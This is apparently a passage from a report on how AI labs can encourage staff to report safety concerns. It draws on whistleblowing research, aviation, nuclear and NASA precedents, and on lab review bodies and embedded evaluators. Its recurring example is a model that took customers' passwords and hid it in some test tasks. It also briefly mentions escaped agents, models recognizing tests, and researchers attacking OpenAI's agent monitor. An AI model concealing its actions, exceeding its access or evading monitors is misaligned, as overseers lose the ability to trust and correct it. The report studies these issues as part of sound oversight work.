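No frontier developer publishes figures on whether its employees know about its internal channel or would use it, so most of the evidence comes from AIWI. In AIWI's interviews with current and former insiders, a large share did not know about their company's internal system or did not understand it. One respondent to its anonymous survey felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected that using them would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination."

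A former insider told AIWI that managers automatically found out when an employee took a training course on whistleblowing. If that is accurate, the company made it risky to learn how to report a problem, even if it carefully protected the reports.

These accounts fit Milliken and colleagues' interviews about silence, in which people worried more about their reputations than about formal punishment. But AIWI doesn't say how many insiders it interviewed or what share distrusted their channels, and people with a grievance have more reason to talk to a whistleblowing charity. AIWI has also designed a fuller anonymous survey with Coventry University, open to staff at six companies including Microsoft AI. The questions cover what concerns staff have, what stops staff from raising them and how companies evaluate them. The survey still relies on volunteers, so it would be better at identifying obstacles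 than at measuring how common they are.

Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that an AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign to get whistleblowing policies published. Koch declined to name the company.

Some distrust of internal channels is probably justified. According to AIWI, 75% of successful whistleblowers to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2021 had first reported internally, while 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC has documented involved people who had done so. If both figures described the same group, people who reported internally first would have faced retaliation at about six times the rate of those who went straight to the SEC (95/75 divided by 5/25).

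The true difference could be much smaller, because the figures describe different groups of people. Part of the gap may also reflect the danger of being identified, since an employer can hardly retaliate against someone it doesn't know about, and a properly anonymous internal channel would reduce that danger too. An employee could still reasonably decide to get legal advice before putting her name on a serious complaint, as AIWI recommends.

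AIWI runs a service called Third Opinion for people who aren't sure they have a complaint. An insider can ask independent experts a question anonymously, without revealing confidential information. Lena might ask whether concealment in three of 200 tasks is unusual. Experts who can't see the records could give her only a rough answer, but that might be enough for her to decide whether to keep looking.

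### Evidence from aviation and nuclear power

Aviation has the best-known confidential reporting system, which began after a crash in 1974. On December 1 of that year, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. About six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody told the pilots at TWA.

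The FAA set up a national system for such reports and then had NASA run it, because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA has operated the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Its analysts can call a pilot with questions, and they remove identifying details before sharing the report. Pilots who report an inadvertent violation can also avoid a penalty under the waiver that Reason described.

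People have sent well over a million reports to NASA's reporting system, which is good evidence that professionals will admit errors if they trust the receiver. The number of accidents the system has prevented is harder to estimate, because aircraft, training and air traffic control have all improved over the same period. The reports are voluntary, so NASA also can't use them to calculate how often a mistake happens.

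An AI lab would have trouble copying NASA's reporting system alone. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, so NASA can describe a mistake without revealing who made it. Only a few people may have tested a particular AI model, and their reports could contain trade secrets. A body that several labs trusted could still collect reports about shared problems, such as tests that models have learned to recognize, and give every lab the kind of warning that TWA never received.

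Pilots mostly report events. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a procedure for experts who disagree with a technical decision, which is closer to Lena's problem. An NRC employee can file a *differing professional opinion*, a written argument that an official position is wrong. A small panel reviews it, and the employee can suggest candidates for one seat. A senior official then decides and gives reasons, and the employee can appeal to a more senior official.

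In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the procedure to argue that the plant should shut down until its owner showed it could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The NRC rejected his opinion and, in 2014, his appeal.

Although Peck lost, the procedure still gave him a review of his argument and a written answer that other engineers could check. Compliance at OpenAI, by contrast, may conclude only that the right people are handling the matter. We can't tell from one case how often such opinions change a decision. The NRC also has an advantage over a lab because it regulates power plants but doesn't own them, so it loses no sales when one of its employees turns out to be right.

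### Reports and lawsuits at other companies

Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analyzed nearly two million internal whistleblowing reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. According to AIWI's summary of their 2020 paper, companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits.

This result suggests that a high volume of reports can be a sign of a healthy channel. If reports simply reflected how much was going wrong, we would expect companies with more of them to have had more legal trouble. Similarly, Edmondson's better-led hospital units had more detected errors.

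The finding doesn't prove that internal reports prevented lawsuits, because companies with decent managers may both encourage reports and break fewer laws. The results also concern fines and lawsuits, and a lab could release an unsafe model without facing either for years.

AIWI also cites a survey by EQS, a company that sells reporting software. A third of the firms that had lost money to misconduct said they had uncovered more than 80% of the losses through their reporting channels. This is weaker evidence because the firms could count only the losses they knew about. A channel that missed most losses could still account for 80% of the ones they found.

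### Too many reports, or reports that change nothing

Managers worry that an open channel will fill with personal grudges, misunderstandings and complaints about things the company has already considered, and some reports will be like that. Suppose a lab receives 500 reports a year, of which 10 describe serious dangers. A reviewer spends an hour on each and forwards 90% of the serious reports and 10% of the others. Investigators then have 58 reports to examine closely, nine of them serious. The first review takes 500 hours, about a quarter of one person's working year, which a company that spends billions of dollars on computing can afford.

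The reviewer in this example still misses one serious report in ten. If the person who filed the report can appeal to a second, equally good reviewer who judges independently, the two together miss only one in a hundred. The lab could reduce the noise more easily by demanding proof with every report, but people who have noticed something odd and can't yet explain it would then not report it. In its policy, OpenAI sensibly takes the opposite approach to misconduct and asks people to report it even if they aren't sure that it qualifies.

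Executives also fear that encouraging reports will encourage leaks. The *Transformer* article, whose writer has worked with many whistleblowers, says that almost all of them tried an official channel before approaching the press. This doesn't show how often channels fail, because journalists seldom meet the people whose channel worked. But it suggests that leaks often follow a failed attempt to raise a concern internally, and that better channels might prevent some leaks.

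The more troubling objection is that a channel can absorb dissent without changing any decisions. An employee files a report, someone thanks her politely, and the launch goes ahead as planned. She has done her duty and has no obvious next step, and the company can cite the channel as proof that it listens.

Some language in OpenAI's policy could discourage employees from questioning decisions. The policy asks employees who dislike a decision to consider whether it was made in good faith, with sound reasoning and real debate. If it was, they should remember that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong." This is true, and no company could function if every objection reopened a decision. But an employee who has to judge her bosses' intentions may forget to ask whether the decision itself was right.

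Employees should be able to tell from a company's answer whether it listened to a concern or merely absorbed it. If Lena's company tells her only that the appropriate stakeholders have considered her concern, she can't tell whether anyone opened the three records. A more specific answer might say that two engineers read them, that the executive responsible for the launch now knows the model concealed what it did, and that the executive is going ahead because customers' systems will block access to stored passwords. Lena may still think this is a mistake, but she can check whether the block works, and if it doesn't, she has specific grounds for an appeal.

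## People appointed to disagree, and the power to stop work

An appeal helps Lena only after she has objected. A company can also make objecting part of somebody's job, so that someone challenges a plan even if everyone else keeps quiet.

A *devil's advocate* argues against a plan because a manager has asked her to, whatever she thinks of it. An *independent reviewer* examines the evidence and reports to someone other than the people who want to go ahead. *Stop-work authority* is the power to halt the work until someone has dealt with a problem.

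A devil's advocate has less reason to fear a reputation as a troublemaker, because her boss asked her to disagree. A reviewer who can read the records himself doesn't have to wait for a nervous employee to describe them. Stop-work authority means that the people who want to proceed have to do the persuading. On the night before the *Challenger* launch, Thiokol's engineers had to convince NASA that the boosters would fail. If one of them had had the authority to halt the launch, NASA would have needed to persuade him that it was safe to go ahead.

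Each of these measures can fail without the others. A devil's advocate may argue well but rely on a summary that leaves out the model's concealment. A reviewer may discover the concealment and be ignored. An executive with the power to stop a launch won't do so over passwords she has never heard about.

### Devil's advocates in experiments

Researchers have tested devil's advocacy since about 1970, usually by giving small groups a business case to solve. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared it with two other methods. In the devil's advocacy groups, half the members wrote a recommendation and the other half attacked it, until the group had a recommendation everyone could accept. In the *dialectical inquiry* groups, half the members wrote a recommendation, the other half wrote a rival one based on opposite assumptions, and the whole group debated both. In the consensus groups, members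 discussed the case until they agreed.

Both kinds of argument led to better recommendations than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry was best at bringing out sound assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their decision more readily and were more eager to work together again. A team that finds arguing unpleasant may soon stop doing it.

Argument seems to help by making better use of each person's abilities. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, found that groups using either kind of structured argument did significantly better than their average member did alone, while consensus groups did not show the same gain.

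Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the earlier experiments found, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), that individuals who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who didn't. The comparison group usually received an expert's advice with no challenge to it, which is an easy standard to beat. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) tested fast-rising middle managers, but still in a laboratory, without the pressure of a launch date.

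### Why sincere dissent works better

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that role-play could replace a person who really disagrees. In one of her experiments, described in Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018), each participant discussed how much compensation to award in a case, and the other people's arguments were preprogrammed. On the first ballot, the participant learned that two others also favored a low award. For some participants, a third person agreed too. For the rest, that person argued for a high award, either as his true opinion or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. He made the same arguments either way.

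Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. The devil's advocate mostly seemed to make people think of more support for the view they already held.

One possible reason was that nobody knew what the devil's advocate really believed. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) therefore told some participants that the advocate agreed with the position she was arguing, told others that she disagreed, and did not tell the rest what she believed. They also measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced. The sincere dissenter did better than all three kinds of devil's advocate.

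Even a sincere dissenter may have less effect once people think of her dissent as a role. If a manager hears an employee's doubts and appoints her devil's advocate for the next meeting, he may weaken her case. Nemeth explains in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that you can't really argue with a person who is pretending. She adds that challenging a unanimous majority frees other people to think for themselves, even if the challenger is wrong.

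The "sincere" dissenter in the compensation experiment was following a script, so the experiment shows the effect of *believing* that a dissenter is sincere. People can also have more thoughts about a case without deciding it well.

*Dissent and Group Decision Quality* (2006) reports a more direct test, in which 135 groups of three chose among four job candidates. The researchers split the information so that nobody could identify the best candidate without learning what the others knew. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong favorite hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups whose members started with different favorites succeeded significantly more often, even when all of those favorites were wrong. Three teams at an AI lab that each hold part of the evidence about a model face a similar problem.

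In another experiment, with 201 employees and managers, real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their first choice. A manager should therefore look for disagreement that already exists, for instance by having everyone write down a recommendation before the meeting. If no one disagrees, a devil's advocate is a reasonable substitute.

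### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a *pre-mortem*, which the psychologist Gary Klein described in *Harvard Business Review* in 2007, the whole team looks for flaws in a plan. The leader tells the team to imagine that the project has failed badly. Each person spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, and then they take turns reading one aloud. The team uses the list to improve the plan.

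Lena might find this much easier than objecting. She could write that the model took a customer's password and hid it, and colleagues would probably think her perceptive rather than disloyal. Everyone writes before anyone speaks, so the others' silence can't influence her list.

The evidence for premortems is weaker than their popularity suggests. Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for future outcomes. He cited a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, but its participants explained invented events, so nobody could check whether their reasons were correct. Participants gave fuller and more concrete explanations when they thought the outcome was certain, but looking back from an imagined future made little difference.

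Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked people to evaluate a plan for a flu epidemic. A pre-mortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than other ways of criticizing it did. Lower confidence helps if the team was overconfident, but people can also lose confidence in a good plan. The researchers did not test whether projects turned out better.

A pre-mortem takes about an hour, so a lab can reasonably try one without much evidence that it works. The lab should ask whether any of the risks the team lists is a reason not to launch, because a team that goes straight to improving the plan can spend the hour on risks without anyone questioning the goal.

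### Do people use the power to stop?

The best-known example of stop-work authority is the cord on Toyota's assembly lines. A worker who sees a defect pulls the cord, and a light shows the team leader where to go. The line stops only if they haven't fixed the problem by the time the car reaches the end of the worker's section.

When many people have the power to stop work, it matters that the first step takes little time. Suppose 200 employees at a lab could each block a launch indefinitely, and each had a 1% chance of doing so for a bad reason. The chance of at least one needless block would be about 87%, and executives would soon abolish the rule. If pulling the cord instead required two engineers to read Lena's three records within a day, and delayed the launch only if they couldn't explain them, a mistaken pull would take up very little of the engineers' time.

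People use the power to stop work if managers treat using it as normal. Workers at a General Motors plant in Fremont, California, told the radio program *This American Life* in 2010 that the line hardly ever stopped, and one remembered it running even after a man fell into the pit. The plant closed in 1982. Two years later, GM and Toyota reopened it as a joint venture and rehired many of the same workers, who now had a cord they could pull to stop the line, and they used it. Their circumstances had also changed, because they had lost their jobs once and had good reason to make the new plant succeed.

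Giving everyone the power to stop work is useless if nobody thinks there is a reason to use it. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig had the authority to stop unsafe work. On April 20, 2010, the crew should have concluded from a pressure test that the well was not sealed, but they accepted a mistaken explanation for the reading and carried on. The well blew out that night, killing 11 people.

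### NASA's technical authority

After the *Columbia* accident, NASA gave its engineers a line of authority separate from the managers responsible for schedules and costs. It first set up an Independent Technical Authority under the agency's chief engineer, then in 2006 moved much of the job to engineers at its centers. Engineering, safety and medical specialists can now refuse to approve a departure from technical requirements. If they and a project manager can't agree, the dispute can go up to NASA's administrator.

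The system faced an early test in June 2006, at the review before the shuttle *Discovery*'s next flight. Chief engineer Christopher Scolese and safety chief Bryan O'Connor both recorded a "no-go" because foam could still break off parts of the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway. He argued that a damaged shuttle's crew could shelter at the space station, and that a delay would leave less time for later flights. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, because they agreed that the crew could shelter at the station. *Discovery* flew in July and landed safely.

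The shuttle's safe return doesn't prove that Griffin was right. But he had final authority and knew about the objection, he had to give reasons that others could examine, and the dissenters kept their jobs. Those are big improvements on 1986, though Scolese and O'Connor could not make him wait.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

AI labs have official reviewers too, but their powers differ a good deal.

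| Reviewer | Who chooses it | What it sees | Can it block a release? | Publicly known to have blocked one? | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | The policy doesn't specify | Full risk reports and staff criticism of them | Apparently | No | Unclear |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leaders | Test results and planned safeguards | No, it makes recommendations | No | The chief executive |
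| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The board | Company briefings on models and safeguards | Yes | No | Probably only the full board |
| Google DeepMind's review councils | Management | Arguments that a model is safe enough | Yes, under the safety framework | No | Probably senior executives |
| METR's team at Anthropic | Anthropic invites METR | Internal tools and much private information | No | No | Anthropic can reject its advice |

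Two co-founders have served as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Jared Kaplan took over from Sam McCandlish in October 2024, according to AI Productivity. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the officer approves decisions to develop or release models based on the company's risk assessments. The officer and the chief executive together make the final decision on whether an assessment is good enough.

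If the officer and the chief executive both have to agree, the officer has a veto. But the policy doesn't specify what happens if they disagree, or whether the chief executive can replace the officer. The power to replace the officer would make the veto much weaker. A co-founder may find it easier than a new employee to defy the chief executive, but he also has more invested in the company's success.

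Anthropic asks its staff to criticize each risk report before the two executives approve it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to keep the company to its mission, then receive the report and the criticism. An objection that both executives reject should still reach the board, though normally after the decision.

The board and the trust must approve the report themselves when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models. This extra check on the race argument is sensible.

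The reports come out every three to six months, not with each release, so a concern about next week's launch may have to wait. But Anthropic promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. In July 2026, it stopped promising to show the unredacted reports to all regular staff and now guarantees access to at least 200 people. It said some of the information had become too sensitive to share so widely, but fewer employees can now spot a mistake in the reports.

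GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The February 2026 rewrite dropped that commitment, so stopping now depends more on the judgment of those in charge. The company later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

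Anthropic's leaders have used their power to stop work. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei said Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months. On November 30, 2026, he announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could catch up. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei may extend the pause if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

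These delays cost money, and a company that cared only about speed would have avoided them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that Anthropic's safety decisions have been expensive, but thinks other considerations left it little choice in several cases. There is no public sign that Kaplan or anyone else had to overrule Amodei. A chief executive's choice to wait is good evidence about that executive, but weak evidence about whether anyone could stop one who didn't want to wait.

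### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a panel of senior employees. It approves the descriptions of possible harms on which OpenAI bases its danger thresholds, reviews test results, and recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leaders can reject its recommendations, but the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees that decision.

In September 2024, OpenAI gave the committee the power to delay releases and made it independent of management under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. The committee may have halted one privately, but employees who don't know of any case have little reason to think that taking a concern to it would work.

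OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is more encouraging. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company's own researchers had raised the concerns. OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence in completing tasks against the risk of unauthorized behavior. The delay is one of the few public cases in which a lab has said it held back a model because of its researchers' concerns.

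The delay would be even more encouraging if we knew who made the decision. OpenAI announced it the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while the company was under strong public pressure over its escaped agents. The same researchers might have had less success if the company had been under less pressure.

At Google DeepMind, the Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research and products, and the AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, concentrates on extreme risks from very capable systems. Under the company's safety framework, a model that reaches a dangerous level of ability can go to outside users only after the appropriate body has accepted the argument that it is safe enough. On paper, this puts the burden of proof on those who want to release the model, which is the rule the *Challenger* engineers needed for launches. Google DeepMind publishes little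 about how the councils vote or what they have turned down, so outsiders can't tell whether they ever refuse anything.

### Outside evaluators as dissenters

An outside evaluator doesn't depend on the lab for a promotion, but until recently evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, working inside a lab with access like an employee's. But the argument is sound, since testing the final model can't reveal what earlier versions did inside the company.

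In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval. But Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

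METR's first big disagreement with Anthropic under these terms was about how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, in which the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

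Both descriptions of 1.97 are accurate, but readers can learn from only one of them that the company is close to a threshold. Lena's manager did something similar when he wrote "minor permission anomalies". An employee might also have noticed the difference, but METR was able to publish it.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This dissent is useful because it separates how dangerous the models were from whether the company had reached a limit it set for itself.

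METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check most of the argument. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster, which is a real concern. METR was at least free to tell readers that evidence had been redacted and how much its findings depended on it.

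The timing limits METR's influence more than the secrecy does. METR published its review on November 5, nearly four months after the July date it covered. A review that late can improve the next report, but it can't delay the models it assesses. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report if the report covers extremely capable models and its public version omits important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Even then, the reviewers may finish after the board has seen the report.

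Another weakness is that evaluators may feel pressure to please the company paying them, as Thiokol's managers did when they reversed themselves for a major customer. Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, and *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

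Outsiders can find problems that insiders have missed. METR's *Updates* describes how a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. But evaluators can't think of every question, and often need someone inside the lab to suggest where to look. OpenAI dismissed staff who had dealt with METR and other safety groups, which may have made such suggestions rarer.

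### When questioning becomes somebody else's job

When a group has an official dissenter, everyone else may feel free to stop questioning. James Thomson, who had worked on Asia policy under President Lyndon Johnson, described this in *The Atlantic* in 1968. Undersecretary of State George Ball doubted the Vietnam War, and officials came to treat him as the in-house devil's advocate, inviting him to make his case from time to time. Ball could feel that he had fought for what was right, and the others could feel that they had listened, while the war continued to escalate.

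Whether appointing a reviewer helps depends on how much less other employees speak up as a result. In the earlier example, ten independent employees who each had a 20% chance of reporting a hazard gave an 89% chance of at least one warning. Suppose the lab then appoints a reviewer who has a 70% chance of catching the hazard. If the employees don't change their behavior, the chance of a warning rises to 97%. If each employee's chance of speaking up drops to 5%, the chance of a warning falls to 82%, and the lab would have been safer without the reviewer. The reviewer improves the chance of a warning only if each employee's chance of speaking up stays above about 10%.

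The result is different where people are already afraid. If each employee has only a 2% chance of speaking up, the chance of a warning is 18% without the reviewer and 75% with the reviewer. It would still be 70% if everyone else fell silent. The objection to appointing an official dissenter is therefore stronger for labs where people argue freely than for the labs that most need one.

A lab can reduce the danger by requiring the reviewer to collect other people's doubts as well as form her own. Before a launch, she could ask each tester privately for the result that worries him most and attach the answers, unedited, to her recommendation. Lena would then have to decide what to write instead of whether to interrupt, and the executive would read about the hidden passwords in Lena's own words.

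## Leaders' conduct, training and measuring whether people speak up

What Lena writes for the reviewer will depend partly on how her manager has treated bad news before. Managers influence what she expects to lose by speaking up and how likely she thinks it is to change anything.

### How managers change the decision to speak

If a manager asks at the end of a launch meeting whether anyone has concerns, Lena would have to delay a room full of people who want to leave in order to raise one. If he instead asks her before the meeting which of the 200 test records surprised her most, she is only answering a question about her job, and she would have to lie to keep the three password cases to herself.

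He can also talk about his own errors, such as a warning sign he missed in last year's model. Lena then has some reason to think he won't hold a false alarm against her.

When an employee is the first to raise a concern, her colleagues will notice how the leader responds. If he opens the records and asks what would settle the matter, they see that raising it did her little harm. If he asks whether she has a fix, they will probably wait to raise their own concerns until they have one.

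A manager can make speaking up seem more useful by telling the team what he did about earlier concerns. In the earlier example, Lena kept quiet when she expected to lose 10 points of goodwill and saw only a 5% chance of a fix worth 100 points. Suppose her manager tells the team that three of the last ten concerns led to a change. If she raises her estimate to 30%, her expected gain is 30 points, so speaking up would be worthwhile even if she expected to lose 25.

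Asking for criticism may achieve little if leaders don't act on it. *Taking Your Team Behind the Curtain* (Coutifaris and Grant, 2021) reports an experiment that randomly assigned some leaders to ask their teams for feedback and others to share criticism they had already received. A year later, sharing criticism had raised psychological safety, but asking for feedback had not. The researchers interviewed leaders and employees two years later. Some of the leaders who asked for feedback had become defensive or had not acted on it. Those who shared criticism had publicly committed to continuing, and their staff became more candid in return. Sharing criticism did not damage the leaders' reputation for competence.

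### Surveys of open managers

Most research on leaders' conduct relies on surveys. In *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice*, Detert and Burris (2007) studied a chain of casual restaurants. They surveyed 3,149 servers, cooks and hosts about their general managers and how much they themselves spoke up, then followed 223 shift managers over ten months. They focused on *openness*, meaning behavior that shows employees their ideas are welcome. A manager can have an open-door policy without showing openness. They also measured *transformational leadership*, which roughly means inspiring people to work toward a shared vision.

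In the larger survey, both kinds of leadership were associated with more speaking up, and they explained an extra 6% of the variation in it. Among the shift managers, only openness was still associated with speaking up after the researchers adjusted for how much each person had spoken up at the start. That adjustment reduced the extra variation explained from 8% to 2%.

Nembhard and Edmondson (2006), in *Making it safe*, define *leader inclusiveness* as leaders' words and deeds that invite and appreciate others' contributions. They think leaders need to both invite contributions and respond to them with appreciation, because an invitation followed by a poor response won't overcome differences in status. They surveyed 1,440 staff in 23 newborn intensive care units in the United States and Canada. Doctors felt safer speaking up than nurses did, and nurses felt safer than respiratory therapists.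 The gap between doctors and the others was smaller in units where nurses and therapists rated the doctors in charge as more inclusive.

Inclusiveness accounted for 55% of the variation in average psychological safety between units, but only about 8% of the variation between individuals. Even in a unit with welcoming doctors, some people were much more comfortable speaking up than others. Of the 40 units invited, 17 did not take part, and fewer than half the staff in the other 23 replied.

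These correlations may overstate the leader's influence. As in other surveys, people who were happy at work may have rated everything highly. Managers also find it easier to be open when their staff make useful, tactful suggestions, so some of the influence may run from staff to manager. Or something else, such as a light workload that leaves everyone more patient, may affect both the manager's openness and the staff's willingness to speak up.

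Adjusting for earlier behavior, as Detert and Burris did, deals with part of this problem, but it also removes a manager's influence on anyone the manager had already encouraged to speak up before the first survey. Detert and Burris also suggest that openness may matter more where leaving is harder than it is for restaurant workers, who can easily find similar jobs nearby. A lab researcher with unvested equity has more to lose by quitting, although her skills are also in demand.

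### A randomized trial at Sandoz

*Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams* (Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe, 2022) describes a randomized trial at Sandoz, then the generic-drug division of Novartis. The managers who got advice were picked at random, so the groups should otherwise be alike. The most recent figures are in *Managing Culture* (Fernández Castro, 2025).

In the fall of 2021, the researchers randomly assigned 684 teams to three groups. Over six weeks, managers in two of the groups received a one-page guide and emails encouraging them to hold regular one-to-one meetings. One version of the guide advised them to ask about each employee's own needs, such as career hopes or relationships within the team. The other advised them to find and remove obstacles to the employee's work. Managers in the control group heard only that a study of meeting habits was under way.

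The analysis covered 544 teams with 4,349 employees. The guide about personal needs raised team psychological safety by about 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, from an average of 83. That is 14% of a standard deviation, a measure of how much teams typically differ. The guide about obstacles raised it by about 0.8 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

The effect was small, but managers received only a few emails and could ignore them. Teams that started in the lowest third gained 4.9 points from the guide about needs. Teams with junior managers gained 3.1 points, while those with senior managers gained almost nothing. The researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory because they designed the trial to measure the average effect.

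Employees also rated the statement "I feel free to speak my mind without fear of negative consequences" for the company as a whole. The guide about needs raised this score by only 0.1 points, and Fernández Castro concludes that the improvement within teams did not spread to the wider organization. That may be right, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 1.9, so the company-wide gain could have been as large as the one within teams.

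Calendar data from 144 teams suggest that the guide about needs led managers to hold more one-to-one meetings, raising the average per employee from about 1.4 a month to about 1.8. But the researchers did not measure whether employees raised more concerns, or whether anyone acted on them. They measured psychological safety soon after the six weeks ended, and the company began sharing the findings with all staff in January 2022, so it is unclear how long the improvement would have lasted.

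### Crew resource management and hospital training

For decades, airlines have trained people to speak up. *Crew resource management* teaches pilots to share information and challenge a captain who may be making a mistake, and teaches captains to listen. United Airlines introduced an early version in 1981, three years after one of its planes ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while the crew dealt with a landing-gear problem. Ten people died. The flight engineer had mentioned the fuel, but the captain did not grasp how urgent it was.

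The evidence for crew resource management training is mixed, although people often cite the training as proof that a profession can learn to speak up. *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006) reviewed 28 published evaluations from aviation, medicine, shipping, nuclear power and the offshore oil industry. Trainees generally liked the training, but its effects on their learning and behavior were mixed, and the review could not establish whether it had made anyone safer.

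The training may well have prevented crashes, but crashes are so rare that the effect would be hard to detect. Suppose an airline without the training has one crash per million flights, and the training halves that rate. We might see five crashes in ten million flights with the training and ten in ten million without it. A gap at least that large would arise about 30% of the time even if the training did nothing. Other improvements in aviation also make it hard to isolate the training's effect, as they do for NASA's reporting system.

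Hospitals have adapted the training for their own teams, and most of the benefits they report concern attitudes. *Interventions to improve team effectiveness within health care*, a systematic review, includes a program that used simulated emergencies in a children's cardiac intensive care unit. Afterward, staff felt more confident and more likely to tell the leader of a resuscitation that the treatment was wrong. The reviewers graded this evidence C, the second lowest of four grades. Staff who say after a course that they would challenge a senior doctor may still hesitate in a real emergency.

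A 2025 evaluation at Queen Elizabeth Hospital, *Transformation of Teamwork and Leadership into Obstetric Safety Culture*, reports better attitudes and behavior among obstetric staff, including more assertiveness. It leaves the effect on mothers' safety to later studies. *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training* (O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh, 2014) calls for more precise outcome measures and for studies that follow several hospitals over time.

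In *Effectiveness of classroom based crew resource management training*, Kemper, de Bruijne and colleagues (2011) blame the training's inconclusive results in hospitals on weak study designs and on how rarely researchers observe staff at work. They planned a trial that would compare trained intensive care units with similar untrained ones, and measure attitudes, behavior and effects on the organization after a year. A lab would need to measure each of these separately, because managers could easily mistake a popular course for an effective one.

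### Measuring silence

An organization can't count the concerns it never hears, but it can estimate how many there are in several ways.

The simplest way to measure whether people speak up is an anonymous survey with a specific question, such as "In the past three months, did you notice a safety problem that you did not report?" This is better than asking people whether they feel safe, because it separates those who kept quiet from those who noticed nothing. At Sandoz, an outside agency collected the answers and gave the company only averages for teams with at least five responses. That rule protects respondents' anonymity, but it would leave a four-person safety team out of the results.

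A coin toss can protect people in small teams when a survey asks whether they have kept quiet about a problem. Everyone tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails, so nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is an admission or a result of the toss. If 60% of the staff say yes, about 50% did so because of the coin, and the other 10% came from the half who answered truthfully. That is about a fifth of that half, which suggests that about 20% of all staff kept quiet about a problem. This method is less precise than asking directly, and with 200 employees the estimate could be off by about 14 percentage points either way.

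After each incident, a lab can also have an interviewer with no say in anyone's evaluation ask people whether they saw it coming and whom they told. The share of incidents that someone foresaw but did not report is a fairly direct measure of silence. Hindsight will inflate this share, since people may remember a passing thought as a clear warning. The interviewer should therefore look for messages or notes from before the incident.

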